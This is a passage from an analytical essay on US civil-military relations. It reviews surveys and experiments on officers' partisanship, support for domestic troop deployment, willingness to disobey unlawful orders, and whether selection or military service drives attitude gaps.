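| National defense overall | 14% | 44% | 49% | 14% |
| Military pay | 42% | 5% | 57% | 2% |
| Weapons | 7% | 45% | 28% | 8% |
| War operations | 6% | 48% | 22% | 18% |
| Aid to foreign militaries | 3% | 63% | 3% | 70% |

The two parties' views on the overall budget were close to mirror images, but hardly anyone in either party wanted to cut soldiers' pay, and large majorities of both wanted to cut aid to foreign militaries. An officer who opposed any cut in weapons spending would have disagreed with 45 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans. Averaging all civilians would hide this difference between the parties, much as averaging the whole Army hides the officers' views.

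These surveys had no separate military sample, so they cannot measure a gap between soldiers and civilians, but they do give reason for caution about the civilian answers. Schake reports in Roll Call's *Disconnect Beneath Praise for U.S. Military* (2016) that 88 percent of Americans were proud of the men and women in the armed forces, but more than half of the YouGov respondents did not know or had no opinion on some basic questions about the military. Only 5 to 9 percent were unsure on the budget items. People can say whether they want to spend more on weapons without knowing much about the forces, so their answers may reflect party loyalty more than a considered view of defense.

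### Whether officers stayed Republican

Dempsey's survey covered only the early part of the Iraq war. To track senior officers afterward, he used the yearly polls that Military Times conducts among its subscribers, weighting the senior officers' answers to match that group as a whole. In 2004, 61 percent of senior officers were Republicans, according to a Military Times poll that Hond cites. Dempsey found a 16 percent drop by 2006, and Hond reports a 13 percent drop by 2008. Neither Dempsey nor Hond specifies whether these are percentage points, so Hond's figure could mean that the Republican share fell to 53 percent, or to 48 percent if the drop is in points. The Democratic share rose only from 11 to 13 percent between 2004 and 2007.

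Later reports conflict on whether the Republican share fell. Military Times (2013) surveyed about 1,800 active-duty troops and found that the Republican share had fallen from 60 percent in 2004 to 41 percent, while the share of independents had nearly doubled to 32 percent. Nine points of the decline came between 2008 and 2009. But Heidi Urben, then a professor at West Point, told The World (2013) that about 60 percent of officers identified as Republicans and that the share had been fairly steady. Urben had surveyed a random sample of Army officers in 2009, according to a review of her work by Air University Press.

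The two samples differ in ways that could account for much of the disagreement. The Military Times respondents were readers of the newspaper who were career-minded officers or mid-grade and senior enlisted members, and Dempsey had criticized an earlier poll in the series for overrepresenting white, older and higher-ranking troops. A change in who subscribed, or in which subscribers replied, would look the same as a change in the military's politics. Urben's random sample is better evidence about Army officers, but it cannot show what happened in the other services or among enlisted troops.

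Lythgoe (2022), in *Are the U.S. Military's Nonpartisan Norms Eroding?*, used the Cooperative Congressional Election Surveys, large national polls that include some service members, to track partisanship in the military from 2008 to 2018. Service members became more likely to identify with a party but did not become stronger partisans. This seems to contradict the Military Times polls, in which the share of independents rose. The two findings could both be right if service members moved away from the Republicans mostly before 2010 and returned to party labels later.

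### Divisions among officers

*From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* covers a more recent period and reports results by party, race and sex. Between December 2017 and March 2020, Susan Bryant, Brett Swaney and Urben surveyed 597 West Point cadets and 621 officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and their equivalents, at the National Defense University and the Army War College. Participation was voluntary and almost three-quarters of the sample belonged to the Army, so the results apply to a military elite, not the whole officer corps.

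| Share who agreed | Republicans | Democrats | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military culture is generally superior to the rest of society | 31% | 15% | 27% | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| It is good for the military to look like and reflect society | 64% | 79% | 67% | 69% | 65% | 78% |
| People who haven't served generally shouldn't question or criticize the military | 22% | 18% | 19% | 28% | 18% | 32% |
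| I would encourage a young person close to me to join | 81% | 67% | 77% | 56% | 74% | 71% |

Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to think military culture superior, and white respondents were twice as likely as Black respondents. Brooks and Grewal had linked this belief to support for limits on civilian authority, so a change in the makeup of the officer corps could affect civilian control even if nobody's opinions changed. In this survey, 18 percent of independents held the belief. If a class of officers were 70 percent Republican, 10 percent Democratic and 20 percent independent, about 27 percent would hold it at the survey's rates. If the class were 40 percent Republican, 40 percent Democratic and 20 percent independent, the figure would be 22 percent. The difference is modest because most officers in every group did not call their culture superior.

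Experience mattered more than party in respondents' views on criticism by civilians. Thirty percent of cadets but only 11 percent of officers thought people who had not served should refrain from it, while the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* attributes the high figure among women largely to the fact that 65 percent of them were cadets, but the published numbers do not support this. About 28 percent of male cadets and 10 percent of male officers agreed. If women of each rank had answered as men did, about 22 percent of women would have agreed, but 32 percent did. The larger share of cadets among women therefore explains only about 4 of the 14 points between women and men. Female officers were also more than twice as likely to agree as male officers, 23 percent compared with 10. The survey did not ask why,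 but some women may have been thinking of outsiders who question whether they belong in combat units.

Black cadets were especially reluctant to recommend military service. Only 38 percent would encourage a young person close to them to join, compared with 77 percent of Black officers. The percentages imply a sample of only about 50 Black cadets, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Unhappy officers may have left before reaching the war colleges, so the gap doesn't show that cadets will become more willing to recommend service as they advance.

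### From party to conduct

An officer's identification as a Republican is a poor guide to whether that officer will do anything partisan. Urben told The World that most of the officers who called themselves Republicans were weak partisans or independents who leaned Republican. Dempsey found that soldiers voted at lower rates than civilians. Officers were the most Republican group in the Army, but according to a review of his book *Our Army* (2010), they took part in politics about as much as civilians did, while enlisted soldiers took part much less.

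Younger troops may since have become more active. Lythgoe found that newer service members were more politically active than both civilians of the same age and colleagues who had served longer. Service members as a whole had also overtaken civilians, but only because civilians had become less active. That decline explains the overall comparison, but the gap between newer and longer-serving members is harder to dismiss, since both belong to the same institution and are supposed to follow the same norm of staying out of partisan politics.

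Most political activity by service members is lawful, including voting and giving money to candidates. However, Article 88 of the military's legal code forbids officers to use contemptuous words against the president and certain other leaders. In surveys of war-college officers and academy cadets during the Obama and Trump presidencies, Urben found that about a third had seen active-duty friends make or share rude or disparaging comments about the president or other elected leaders.

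The share of officers who make such comments could be far below a third, because the question was about friends, and one person's post can reach hundreds of people. If only 1 percent of service members posted insults, and each respondent followed 40 service members chosen at random, a respondent would have about a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of having seen insults from at least one of them. The real rate may be higher than 1 percent, because friends overlap and tend to share opinions, but the survey can't establish it. Some of the friends may also have been enlisted, and Article 88 does not apply to enlisted members.

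The remarks appeared under presidents of both parties, which is some evidence that Republican officers' dislike of Democrats did not cause them. The evidence is incomplete because the question also covered other elected leaders, so a Republican could have insulted Democrats in Congress while Trump was president. Urben's earlier article *Party, Politics and Deciding What Is Proper* (2013) found that most Army officers still thought the active-duty military should not criticize civilian leaders publicly, though fewer than in the late 1990s. Many of those who had seen the insults probably disapproved of them.

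Retired officers have more freedom to take sides than serving ones, but few do so. Urben estimates that fewer than 10 percent of some 7,500 retired generals and admirals have endorsed candidates or made partisan comments in public. She nonetheless considers their endorsements the most damaging breach of the military's nonpartisan norm, because most Americans assume that retired officers speak for those still serving. A few retired officers can therefore make the military look partisan, whatever party its other members belong to.

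Unlike surveys, donation records let researchers see what officers did without relying on what they report. *Polarized Patriots* (2025), a study of political giving by officers, argues that public donation records are likely to reveal partisan and ideological divides among donors. But these records are limited as evidence about officers in general, because most people never donate and federal law does not require campaigns to itemize donors who give $200 or less. In a group of 1,000 senior officers with the 2004 party split, 610 would be Republicans and 130 Democrats. If 2 percent of the Republicans and 6 percent of the Democrats gave money, there would be about 12 Republican donors and 8 Democratic ones. The donors would look far more evenly divided than the officers, even if every officer reported their party honestly and every donor gave to their own party.

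In an earlier set of records, described in The New Republic's *What The Military Really Thinks*, the Republican share of contributions from members of the Army fell from 71 percent before the Iraq war to 51 percent early in the 2008 campaign. The leading recipients of military contributions were Barack Obama, with about $27,000, and Ron Paul, with at least $19,250, both of whom opposed the war. These sums were so small that a dozen donors could have supplied all of Obama's total under the limit at the time of $2,300 per election. The shift is consistent with discontent over Iraq, but it may reflect the choices of a few unusually motivated people.

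Party predicts which side service members will favor better than it predicts whether they will act. In an experiment reported in *Partisan Bias Among U.S. Military Service Members and Veterans*, Lythgoe (2020) asked service members and veterans to judge whether three political activities were appropriate. The activities benefited the respondent's own party, the opposing party or an unspecified one. Respondents were more tolerant when their own party benefited. Because the activities were otherwise the same, party loyalty must have affected how strictly they applied the rules.

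That is a judgment about other people's behavior, and someone who excuses a partisan speech may never give one. Such judgments still matter for enforcement, because the military relies on officers to correct one another. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* cites earlier research in which Democratic Army officers were more likely than Republican ones to feel uncomfortable sharing their political views with co-workers. They were also more likely to report that other officers had encouraged them to vote a particular way. In a unit where most officers share a party, those who notice such pressure may be the least able to object to it.

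Lythgoe's experiment was inconclusive on whether nonpartisan norms reduced the bias. His later dissertation, *The Soldier and the Citizen* (2022), concluded that the norms can reduce it when people are reminded of them. Commanders may be able to do this by reminding their officers of the rules before an election.

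## Troops at home and unlawful orders: a paired experiment and a poll

Lythgoe's respondents were more tolerant of political activity that helped their own party. The same bias would be more dangerous if a president sent soldiers against protesters, because officers might welcome or resist the mission depending on the protesters' politics. Hanson and Knuppe, in *Polarization vs. Professionalism*, tested for this in 2022 with a vignette experiment, in which respondents judge a short invented story and researchers vary one detail at random. They gave the same questionnaire to 827 American voters and to 137 officers studying at the Naval War College, most of whom had served more than ten years.

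### A besieged capitol and a downtown riot

In one story, the 2028 presidential election comes down to fewer than 1,000 votes in Wisconsin. Officials declare a winner after two recounts, but news organizations doubt the result, and the loser refuses to concede. The loser's supporters surround the State Capitol to stop the legislature from certifying the vote. They grow more violent, and the state police may be unable to protect the governor and the legislators.

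The other story takes place in Pittsburgh in 2026, where activists occupy a park in a dispute over a statue of a senator with suspected links to the Ku Klux Klan. A police officer shoots and kills one of them. Over the next week, protesters burn more than twenty shops and restaurants, beat five police officers with bats and chains, and break the legs of two bystanders. The police commissioner asks for federal help.

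Respondents were randomly assigned to read about Democratic or Republican protesters. After each story, they said separately whether they supported each of three measures: the president sending a unit of the Army's 101st Airborne Division with the governor's permission, the police receiving lethal military-style equipment such as assault rifles, and the governor encouraging armed neighborhood watch groups to help.

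| Measure | Civilians, capitol | Civilians, riot | Civilians, both stories | Officers, both stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the Army | 61% | 72% | 67% | 23% |
| Arm the police heavily | 47% | 60% | 53% | 64% |
| Encourage armed volunteers | 38% | 37% | 37% | 6% |

Officers were 44 points less likely than civilians to support sending the Army, and more than half of them strongly disagreed with it. But they were 11 points more willing than civilians to arm the police heavily, so they were not more lenient toward the protesters. Their backgrounds don't explain the gap either. Most students at the college are men with degrees, and in the civilian sample such men were more willing than other civilians to send troops.

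The protesters' party made almost no difference to civilians' support for sending in the Army. In the capitol story, 64 percent supported sending it against protesters from the opposing party and 60 percent against protesters from their own. In the riot story, both figures were 73 percent. Respondents had noticed the party labels, since more than 90 percent could identify the protesters' party afterward. Among strong partisans, the difference in the capitol story was ten points. That was not statistically significant in so small a group, but some bias is still possible.

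The evidence that officers were impartial is weaker. In the capitol story, their support for sending the Army differed by eight points depending on whether the protesters were from their own party or the opposing one. In the riot story, it differed by five points in the other direction. Hanson and Knuppe reasonably treat this as no effect. But with 137 officers divided into two groups, the margin of error on each difference is about 14 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point bias.

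The stories also state that the crowd is violent and the police are overwhelmed, which people dispute in real life, and they don't name the president. Party matters more when respondents know who is giving the order. Michigan Public's *Americans are split on wanting the National Guard to monitor voting* (2026) reports that close to half of Americans supported putting the Guard at polling places for that year's midterm elections, although a federal order to do so would have been illegal. Republicans were especially open to the idea.

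### How far the civilian figure depends on the question

The 67 percent figure measures support for sending the Army when local police are losing control, not a preference for soldiers over the alternatives. In *I'm from the Government, and I'm Here to Help*, Blankshain, Cohn and Lupton used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a decision at once to find how much each one matters. Their respondents generally preferred the police or the National Guard to the military, and supported intervention less in protests than in natural disasters or terrorism. In *The American public are skeptical of using the military* (2024), Blankshain describes the public as "leery" of using the military for domestic policing.

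Polls with other wording have produced varied results. In the Reagan National Defense Survey, 55 percent supported using the Guard to help local police with major disturbances and violent crime, according to *Survey* by NGAUS, the National Guard's association. But in an October 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken during real deployments to cities, most Americans said the president should use troops only against external threats (Task & Purpose, 2025). A respondent could agree with both statements by thinking of the Guard in one case and the regular Army in the other.

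The civilian figure may also be out of date. Seck (2026), in *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*, reports that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2026. In Hanson and Knuppe's survey, people with little trust in the military were less willing to send the Army, so support may have fallen since 2022.

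### Professional norms or mistaken law

Hanson and Knuppe attribute the officers' opposition to a norm of non-interference, which holds that the armed forces should stay out of domestic political unrest even when the law allows them to act. The officers may instead have misunderstood the law. Several wrote to the researchers insisting that the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 made such deployments illegal. The act restricts the use of troops as police, but it has large exceptions, including the Insurrection Act of 1807. Hanson and Knuppe had written both stories to fit these exceptions.

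They preferred the explanation based on norms for two reasons. First, if officers were merely repeating something they had learned in the military, veterans and people with friends or relatives in the forces should have picked it up too, but both groups were about as willing as other civilians to send the Army. Second, officers with more than twenty years of service were more opposed than the rest. In the capitol story, 13 percent of them supported sending the Army, compared with 28 percent of officers with less service. In the riot story, the figures were 18 and 33 percent. Officers learn basic rules early, so a simple misunderstanding should be as common among majors as among colonels.

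Neither reason is conclusive. Veterans made up only about 9 percent of the civilian sample (some 74 people), and many veterans left the military as young enlisted soldiers who never attended a war college. Soldiers' relatives may never have heard of the Posse Comitatus Act. Hanson and Knuppe observe, from their experience with military students, that instruction on this subject often blurs the difference between what the law forbids and what the profession discourages. If so, a colonel who has taken more of these courses may hold the mistaken belief more firmly.

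The difference by length of service is also less certain than it looks. In the capitol story, roughly 7 of the 55 or so officers with more than twenty years of service supported sending the Army, compared with 23 of the other 82. If two more of the long-serving officers had supported it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The similar result in the riot story adds only limited support because the same officers answered both. Even if the difference is real, it could reflect years of training or the promotion of officers who had always held the norm.

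The officers' other answers favor Hanson and Knuppe's explanation somewhat more. Almost all officers opposed "going public" when civilian leaders ignore military advice, while a plurality of civilians accepted it. A general belief that the military should keep out of politics would explain that difference, but a law about policing would not. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a random half of the officers a lawyer's statement that the deployment was legal. If those officers remained as opposed to it as the rest, a mistake about the law could not be the main reason for their opposition.

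### How certain is the 44-point gap?

Two kinds of uncertainty affect the gap. Sampling error arises because a different random draw of people would have given slightly different percentages. For the difference between two groups, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p* is the share of each group that supports sending the Army and *n* is the size of the group. With 67 percent of 827 civilians and 23 percent of 137 officers, this gives

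1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/827 + 0.23 × 0.77/137) = 0.077

The gap is therefore 44 points, give or take about 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the officers, whose figure has a margin of 7 points, compared with 3 for the civilians, so doubling the civilian sample would hardly have narrowed the range. Even the low end, 36 points, is a very large gap, so chance cannot explain it.

The formula assumes random samples, but neither sample was random. The civilians came from an online panel that the survey company Qualtrics matched to the population on sex, age and education. The officers were students who volunteered, and the formula doesn't account for the roughly 80 percent of students who didn't respond.

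The officers who answered and supported sending the Army made up 0.20 × 23 = 4.6 percent of all students. Going by the survey alone, support in the whole college could have been anywhere from about 5 percent, if every student who did not answer was opposed, to 4.6 + 80 = 84.6 percent, if all of them were in favor. At the top of that range, a larger share of officers than of civilians would have supported sending the Army.

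Such extremes are implausible, and it is more useful to ask how different the missing officers would have to be. For the college as a whole to match the civilians' 67 percent, support among those who did not answer would have to be

(67 − 4.6) / 0.80 = 78 percent

That is more than three times the rate among those who answered. It is hard to see why officers who favored sending the Army would have been so much less likely to answer. The gap would halve to 22 points if only about 50 percent of the missing officers favored sending the Army, which is unlikely but less far-fetched. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size. The officers who answered may also have been politically unusual. Only 36.5 percent were Republicans and 41 percent were independents, whereas 64 percent of the Triangle survey's officers were Republicans, though the Naval War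 College sample came more than twenty years later.

### Access to military respondents

Researchers normally deal with missing respondents by comparing those who answered with everyone they invited. If women were 15 percent of the students but 30 percent of the respondents, for example, they could give each woman's answers less weight. Hanson and Knuppe could not do this because college officials had asked them not to record age, race or education, to protect the officers' anonymity. That protection may have persuaded some officers to take part.

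Hanson was on the college's faculty at the time, as Lawfare notes, and its administrators distributed the questionnaire. A researcher without such a position would have had difficulty reaching these officers. Institutions that control access also decide which subjects are off limits. The Army kept Dempsey from asking about party affiliation, and the war colleges that allowed a survey on dissent barred any analysis by party. The Naval War College did allow questions about party, which the experiment required. Its students may still have recognized which answers their profession approves of, although the instructions told them there were no correct answers.

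When a military cooperates, researchers can run far more ambitious studies than an outside pollster could arrange. *Is support for authoritarian rule contagious?* (Dahlum, Torbjørn Hanson and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in the Norwegian Armed Forces that randomly assigned soldiers to shared rooms at boot camp. This let the researchers study how roommates influence one another's support for leaders with authoritarian leanings.

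Pollsters who work without official help can ask whatever they want, but they mostly reach veterans. An online poll described in Smithsonian Magazine drew 922 veterans and 109 active-duty members. In the Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024), 47 percent of the "military" respondents were 65 or older and 8 percent were under 30.

Hanson and Knuppe's results show how much this mixing can matter, because their veterans answered like civilians. If 23 percent of serving officers and 60 percent of veterans supported sending the Army, a poll with the Smithsonian's mix of 109 serving troops and 922 veterans would report 56 percent support among "the military", and a 44-point gap with the public would appear to be 11 points. Headlines can hide the mixing. Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026)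 bases its title on an advocacy group's finding that 49 percent of serving troops, veterans and family members combined opposed the operation.

### The 2025 poll on unlawful orders

A deployment like the ones in the experiment would be lawful, so an officer who opposed it would still have to carry it out. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, points out that military doctrine clearly requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. In Feaver's terms, refusing an illegal order is not shirking, because civilians have no authority to order crimes.

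The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty troops about such orders between June 13 and 30, 2025. Nine percent said they would "obey any order", another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment, according to The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). The researchers concluded that the remaining 80 percent understood their duty to disobey. Asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians. More respondents cited international law than American law, and some expected new domestic laws to permit acts they considered illegal.

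Neither that article nor the announcement by UMass Amherst (2025) explains how the lab recruited its respondents. This is a serious omission because most outside polls reach few serving troops. If the lab had drawn 818 names at random and everyone had answered, the 9 percent figure would have a margin of error of 2 points. But without knowing whom the lab invited and how many declined, no one can calculate even a worst-case range like the one possible for the Naval War College.

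The answers also depended on which questions came first. When the lab asked first about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent of troops said they would obey. When troops first thought and wrote about unlawful orders, 56 percent said they would. If the lab randomly split the troops into two equal groups, the 13-point difference is about twice its margin of error. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law made them 8 points more willing to disobey an order to do so.

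Eighty percent recognized a duty to disobey unlawful orders, but 56 percent of the troops who first reflected on that duty would still have bombed the city. If the 80 percent figure also held in that group, troops who did not recognize the duty made up at most 20 of those 56 points, so at least 36 percent of the group accepted that some orders are illegal and were still willing to carry out this one. Some may have thought it lawful in certain circumstances, such as retaliation, and others may have thought it unlawful but expected to obey anyway. A separate question about whether the order was legal would have distinguished the two.

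That same month, the lab and the polling company YouGov asked a different sample a similar question. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that 44 percent of 750 veterans and active-duty members would comply with an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 42 percent would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other". Many in the last group wanted more information or said it depended on whether the United States had suffered a nuclear attack first. The lower figure could be due to the additional option, the older sample, or the American strikes on Iran during the survey. Because the results differ by 25 points, 44 percent against 69, neither is a reliable estimate of the share of troops who would obey.

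### From answers to conduct

In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, says whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question". A survey respondent risks nothing by promising to refuse, but a soldier who refuses a real order faces a court-martial if it turns out to be lawful. A soldier who obeys faces prosecution if the order was plainly illegal. The soldier may have minutes to decide, with a commander present and without most of the facts that a survey question supplies. Between a third and a half of the troops in the 2025 poll said they would disobey orders to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city, but some imagined doing so indirectly, by asking questions, creating diversions or leaving without permission.

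What other people do can also affect whether a soldier obeys. The Conversation cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found in real cases that when some troops disobey, others find it easier to summon the courage to join them. If so, a few open refusals could lead to many more, and a unit in which most soldiers privately object could still obey if nobody refuses first. In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) tested leaders' influence in an experiment on American service members. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect. Surveys taken in calm conditions cannot show which messages troops would hear in a crisis.

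Disapproval of a lawful mission may have little visible effect on conduct. For *'It embarrasses me to be involved'* (2026), NPR interviewed three National Guard members who objected to the deployment in Washington, D.C., but had served in it for many months. They spoke anonymously because they were barred from talking publicly. Three volunteers are not a representative sample of the Guard, but their accounts fit Feaver's model, in which disagreement alone does not lead to disobedience. One said the mission had made him less keen on his normal Guard duties, so the harm to the military may come later, when members decide whether to stay.

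In extreme cases, soldiers can obey an order and later revolt. *Mixed Messages* (Joyce 2021) describes the Liberian rice riots of 1979, when President William Tolbert personally ordered soldiers to fire on demonstrators. The United States had been training the Liberian military for 18 years, both to obey civilians and to respect human rights, and Tolbert's order forced soldiers to choose between the two. They fired, and more than 40 protesters died in the chaos that followed. Resentment of the order contributed to the coup that overthrew Tolbert the next year.

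## Selection or service: where the human gap comes from

In Hanson and Knuppe's survey, the longest-serving officers were the most opposed to sending the Army, and in the Triangle survey, senior officers differed more from the civilian elite than junior officers did. Neither survey could show whether service had changed these officers' opinions or whether colleagues with other opinions had left.

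Suppose that 60 percent of officers and 40 percent of civilians hold some opinion. Perhaps 60 percent of the officers already held it when they joined, and selection produced the whole gap. Perhaps only 40 percent did, and another 20 percent adopted it because of their service. Or perhaps 70 percent did, and service led some to drop it. A single survey would find 60 and 40 in every case, but the remedies would differ. If service had been bringing officers closer to civilians, shortening their training to reduce the gap would widen it.

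To separate the effects of selection and service, researchers have questioned recruits before they join, followed the same people for years, and compared men who were called up in a draft lottery with men who were not.

### Before they join

A survey of teenagers taken before they enlist can't pick up any effect of service. *Military Propensity and Enlistment* used this approach with large national samples of American high school seniors and followed many of them into adulthood. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976–1997* (Bachman and colleagues, 2000) found that young men entering the military were slightly more hawkish than those entering civilian jobs. The small difference suggests that enlisted recruits begin close to their civilian peers on the use of force. According to Garnett and colleagues, who review this literature in their Canadian study, Bachman's team concluded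 that both selection and socialization shaped soldiers' values.

Selection continues after people join. In a study for the Navy, *Values, Preferences and Perceptions Concerning Military Service*, Bachman (1974) found that the people who would have broadened the range of views in the service were the least likely to enlist or re-enlist. Suppose 50 of 100 recruits hold an opinion. After their first term, 10 of those 50 leave, along with 25 of the 50 who don't hold it. Of the 65 who remain, 40 hold the opinion, so the share holding it has risen from 50 to 62 percent although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who surveyed recruits on arrival and a different group of soldiers five years later would wrongly attribute the 12-point rise to service.

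Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat the military's influence as selection. *Attitudes and opportunities* (2008) compared high school seniors with students entering the Naval Academy to study both self-selection and "anticipatory socialization", in which people adopt the outlook of a group they expect to join. A girl who decides at 14 to become a naval officer may spend four years reading about the Navy and talking to sailors. Researchers who surveyed her on her first day at the academy would attribute her opinions to selection, even if the Navy had done much to form them.

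### The same men eight years apart

*The Effect of Military Service on Political Attitudes* (Jennings and Markus, 1977) draws on interviews with 674 men in 1965, when they were high school seniors, and again in 1973. About half had served on active duty in between. The 1965 answers let Jennings and Markus compare veterans with civilians who had started from similar positions. The veterans were somewhat less cynical and took a wider view of public affairs, and the two groups also differed over the Vietnam War.

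For one outcome, a scale of how far a man's attention extended beyond local affairs to national and world ones, Jennings and Markus give the full equation:

attention in 1973 = 3.77 + 0.210 × attention in 1965 + 0.924 × service − 0.173 × years since discharge

Service is coded as 1 for veterans and 0 for civilians, so a man who had just left the military scored 0.92 points higher than a civilian with the same 1965 score. Three years after discharge, the difference had fallen to 0.924 − 3 × 0.173 = 0.41 points, and after a little more than five years it was gone. If other effects of service fade in the same way, studies of veterans will underestimate how much the military influences people still serving.

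A panel study removes differences that existed at the start, but the men who served might have developed differently from the civilians even without serving. The civilians' views were also changing, partly because of the draft itself. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker showed this in 2011 by looking up the draft numbers of 260 members of the same panel.

### Draft lotteries

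From 1969 the United States decided the order of call-up by drawing birth dates at random. Men with low lottery numbers faced the draft, while those with high numbers were safe. Since the numbers were random, the two groups should have held the same opinions beforehand.

Erikson and Stoker, in a summary reprinted by Washington Monthly, report that men with low lottery numbers became more antiwar, more liberal and more Democratic in their voting, but not because of military service. The men's ages help explain this. Most members of the class of 1965 were born around 1947. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, calculate that for white men born between 1944 and 1949, a low number raised the chance of serving by only about 2 percentage points, because most had already enlisted or obtained deferments. The lottery threatened these men without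 putting many more of them in the military, and their politics changed in response to the threat. Some of the difference between veterans and civilians in the 1973 interviews may therefore have come from civilians who had feared the draft.

White men born from 1950 to 1952 provide a better test, because for them a low number raised the chance of serving by 17.1 points. Green and Hyman-Metzger examined the answers that such men gave to the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, between 1978 and 2021. They found no detectable effect on party, ideology or presidential vote. Most men's service did not depend on their number, so the effect of service itself has to be worked out by division:

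effect of service = difference in attitude between low and high numbers ÷ difference in the share who served

On party identification, men with low numbers were 0.068 standard deviations closer to the Democrats. Dividing by 0.171 gives an effect of service of about 0.40 standard deviations toward the Democrats, with a margin of error of about 0.70. The true effect could therefore be anything from a very large move toward the Democrats (1.10) to a moderate one toward the Republicans (0.30). This result counts against service having turned these men into strong Republicans, but it does not show that service had no effect.

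Larger records support the conclusion that any lasting effect on party affiliation was small. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes or Behavior?*, searched a large database of registered voters and found that men with high and low draft risk were equally likely to register as Democrats or as Republicans. Their own surveys in 2014–16 found no appreciable effect on a wide range of attitudes. But *Political Attitudes and the Vietnam War*, a study of college-educated men, found that those with more intense military experience were more conservative in 1990–91, after controlling for their politics in 1966. Unlike the lottery studies, it relied on the men's memories of their 1966 politics, and a conservative veteran of 45 may wrongly remember having been a conservative student.

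Service may have changed racial attitudes. White men with low draft lottery numbers later expressed more favorable views of Black people and of policies to help them, and the estimated effect on those who served because of the draft was about 0.43 standard deviations. Men born in 1953, who received lottery numbers but were never called up, showed no such change, which suggests that the cause was service rather than the lottery itself. However, Green and Hyman-Metzger had planned to test 28 outcomes, so the result could have arisen by chance. According to the supplement to their article, men with low numbers were also slightly less supportive of defense spending, but that difference was not statistically significant.

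These findings apply to reluctant recruits, most of whom served for a few years during an unpopular war. No lottery assigns people to a twenty-year career as an officer, so the strongest method is limited to the kind of service least like that of the officers in the Triangle survey.

### Volunteers and draftees

In *Would You Like to Know More?*, Chatagnier and Klingler (2023) tried to measure selection and socialization in the same data. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans in each of two waves, about half of them veterans. To estimate the effect of service, they matched veterans with non-veterans on eleven predictors of joining, such as having a parent who served and growing up near a military base. To estimate selection, they compared veterans who had freely volunteered with similar veterans who had been drafted or had enlisted because of the draft.

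Selection and service had opposite effects. Veterans as a whole were more Republican than non-veterans, but they were more liberal and more Democratic than matched non-veterans. True volunteers were more conservative and more Republican than draftees. According to Chatagnier (2022), conservatives are more likely to join, and service moderates them, but they leave still somewhat more conservative than other people. They moderated mainly on social issues, and Chatagnier suggests this may come from close ties with a broad group of comrades. The lottery evidence on racial attitudes fits that suggestion.

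If Chatagnier and Klingler are right, selection explains more than the entire gap between veterans and non-veterans. For example, if a survey finds that veterans are 10 points more Republican than non-veterans, and service made them 5 points less Republican, selection must have contributed 15 points.

The estimate of the effect of service is more convincing than the estimate of selection. The eleven matched traits can't capture everything that leads a person to enlist, but whatever they missed probably made veterans more conservative, since conservatives are keener to join. Better matching would then make the leftward effect of service look larger. The estimate of selection relies on veterans' own accounts of why they joined. A man who became a proud conservative after leaving the Army may prefer to remember that he volunteered freely, which would exaggerate selection.

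Good Authority describes an earlier analysis that found the reverse. It used large election surveys from 2008 and 2012 and found that military service moved people to the right, even after controlling for age and other demographic factors. But these controls, like those in the Triangle study, could miss differences in family background. Chatagnier and Klingler address those differences directly by matching on parents' service.

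The gap is larger among younger people, which also suggests selection. Gallup analyzed more than 138,000 interviews from 2009 and found that veterans and serving members were 15 points more Republican than others among people aged 25 to 29, but only 2 points more among people aged 85 and over. The oldest group had been young during the Second World War, when the draft took men of all political views, while those in the youngest group who served had all volunteered. The same pattern could arise if service made people more Republican and the effect wore off over the decades, but the lottery studies found little sign of such an effect.

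*The Growing Conservatism of White Veterans Since the 1970s* (2025) examines how the gap between veterans and nonveterans has changed. If military life by itself made people conservative, veterans of the draft era should have differed from nonveterans too, so a gap that grew after the draft ended is easier to attribute to who volunteers. This evidence is not conclusive, because military life also changed after 1973, and older veterans may have switched parties long after leaving the military. Focusing on white veterans rules out the possibility that changes in the racial makeup of the forces altered the average.

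### What training changes

Cadets are useful for studying socialization because they spend four years in an institution designed to shape them, and civilian students of the same age provide a comparison. Rohall and colleagues compared the two groups in 2006 and concluded that selection caused the gap. Garnett and colleagues attributed most of the differences to sex and party affiliation, and West Point had many more men than a civilian college. The two groups' views also converged for a time after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

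That conclusion is sound where it rests on sex, since an academy doesn't change its students' sex, but it could change their party. If four years at West Point had turned some Democrats into Republicans, who then adopted Republican views on defense, comparing cadets only with civilians of the same party would hide that effect and make selection look more important than it was.

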